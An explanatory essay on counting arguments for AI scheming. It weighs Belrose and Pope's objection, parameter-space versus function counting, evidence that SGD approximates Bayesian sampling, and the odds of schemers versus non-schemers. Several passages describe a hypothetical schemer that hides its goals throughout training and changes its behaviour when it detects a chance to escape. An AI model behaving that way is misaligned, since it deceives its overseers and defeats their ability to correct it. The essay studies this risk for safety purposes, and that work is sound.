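Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that both versions rely on the principle of indifference. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible answers, so an enormous number of functions fit the training examples perfectly. If we pick one of these functions uniformly at random, it answers each unseen problem correctly with probability 1/19,999. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

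Badly generalising networks exist. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which researchers rewarded image classifiers for errors on unseen images. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training images and no better than chance on the unseen ones. Ordinary training could in principle have produced such a network, but it produced one with 98.5% accuracy on new images.

The objection defeats the strict argument as a count of functions, but its effect on the hazy version is less clear. A defender can reply that someone who knew nothing about how networks generalise would have been right to take failure on new problems seriously, and that evidence about addition settles the question only for tasks like addition. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 post that uses Bertrand's chords to make the same objection, also grants that our ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about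 future systems' goals.

### Functions and parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Equal weights on parameter settings therefore give unequal weights to functions. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 parameter settings for 16 possible functions:

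| Function | Parameter settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 other functions, including AND | 1 |
| Each of the remaining 3 functions | 0 |

Now suppose the training examples cover every pair of inputs except two 1s, and the output is 0 in all of them. The unit can compute two functions that fit these examples, "always 0" and AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The probability of "always 0" is 1/2 if functions are weighted equally, but 12/13 if parameter settings are weighted equally.

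Evan Hubinger and others made a similar point in reply to Belrose and Pope. If we count parameter settings or computer programs instead of functions, simple functions get more weight because they leave more of the parameters or code free to vary. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits, and a simple rule uses only the first 10. The other 10 bits can take any values, so 1,024 strings implement the rule. Only 32 strings implement a rule that needs 15 bits. Counting this way doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise.

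A bias towards simplicity helps only if the true pattern is simple in the same sense. In the two-input example, the parameter count strongly favours the wrong function if the truth is AND. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines a theory of prediction that favours simpler programs, argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions. It discusses a proposal by Mingard and colleagues, related to earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, that deep networks generalise well because their bias towards simplicity matches the structure of real data. Even if this is correct, we still have to find out what counts as simple for a given network.

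### Which functions training finds

Developers usually set a network's initial parameters at random, so there is a real probability distribution over parameters before training, which is a better source of starting probabilities than an imagined list of functions. But developers then adjust the parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the loss. The result will match a random draw from the networks with a low loss only if gradient descent produces functions in the same proportions as that draw would.

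Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network in steps, estimating each one from a small batch of examples. According to Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) found evidence that SGD approximates Bayesian updating, with the distribution of functions from randomly initialised networks as the prior. Chiang and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison by drawing parameters at random until a network had a low enough training loss. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised much as those trained by gradient descent do.

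Random search is impractical for larger networks, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a network that training has already found and estimate the probability that a random initialization would land in the region around it. They move away from its parameters in many directions until its outputs change too much, then use the distances to estimate this probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The comparison between networks matters more than the absolute number.

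One experiment compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller neighbourhood, as we would expect if networks that generalise well occupy more of the parameter space. Earlier in training it had the larger one, probably because the poisoning had slowed its learning.

The method measures the region around a single parameter setting, so it can miss distant settings that produce the same function. Scherlis and Belrose also say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think exact Bayesian sampling is probably a false description of real training, and favour a weaker hypothesis in which the volumes of whole low-loss regions determine where training tends to end up. Their results fit that hypothesis but don't confirm it.

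### What this means for scheming

These measurements are evidence against giving all functions equal weight, but none of them compares schemers with non-schemers. If both kinds of model fit the training data equally well and training approximates Bayesian updating, the likelihoods cancel, so the training loss doesn't change the prior odds between them.

If we again treat models as strings of bits, the disagreement is about the sizes of two numbers: G, the bits it takes to specify the intended goal, and D, the extra bits it takes to give a model the ability to scheme. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so specifying a schemer doesn't require the G bits. The odds of a schemer to a non-schemer are then about 2^(G−D) to 1. If G is 20 and D is 10, a schemer is about 1,000 times as likely. If G is 10 and D is 20, it is about 1,000 times less likely.

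The strict counting argument in effect assumes that G is large and D is small. G could be small if a network has already learned what its instructions mean and can easily refer to them. D could be small if the network already makes long-term plans for other purposes. One reply to Belrose and Pope adds that scheming takes more computation, since the model must track both the truth and the story it is telling. Real networks aren't bit strings, so even good estimates of G and D would be only a rough guide.

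Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument only removes a reason for a high probability, so it can't by itself support such a low one. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is relevant, but useful models often have to react to small details too, such as a "not" in an instruction.

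Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. Some philosophers would allow indifference only between fundamental causes, so it might apply to goals if a network stored its goal in a separate component. Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn many specific habits, which people then describe as goals. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

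Counting also leaves out the path that training takes. Carlsmith notes that gradient descent would have to turn a non-schemer into a schemer through tiny changes that each improve the reward. He considers this a serious objection to one account of how schemers arise, but he doesn't rule that account out. A model might also acquire long-term goals for other reasons before it understands that it is in training.

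Langosco and colleagues trained a model to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this, because the two goals led to different behaviour in those levels. A schemer that always recognises training would behave like a non-schemer throughout training, so more varied examples would help only if some of them led it to mistake training for real use.
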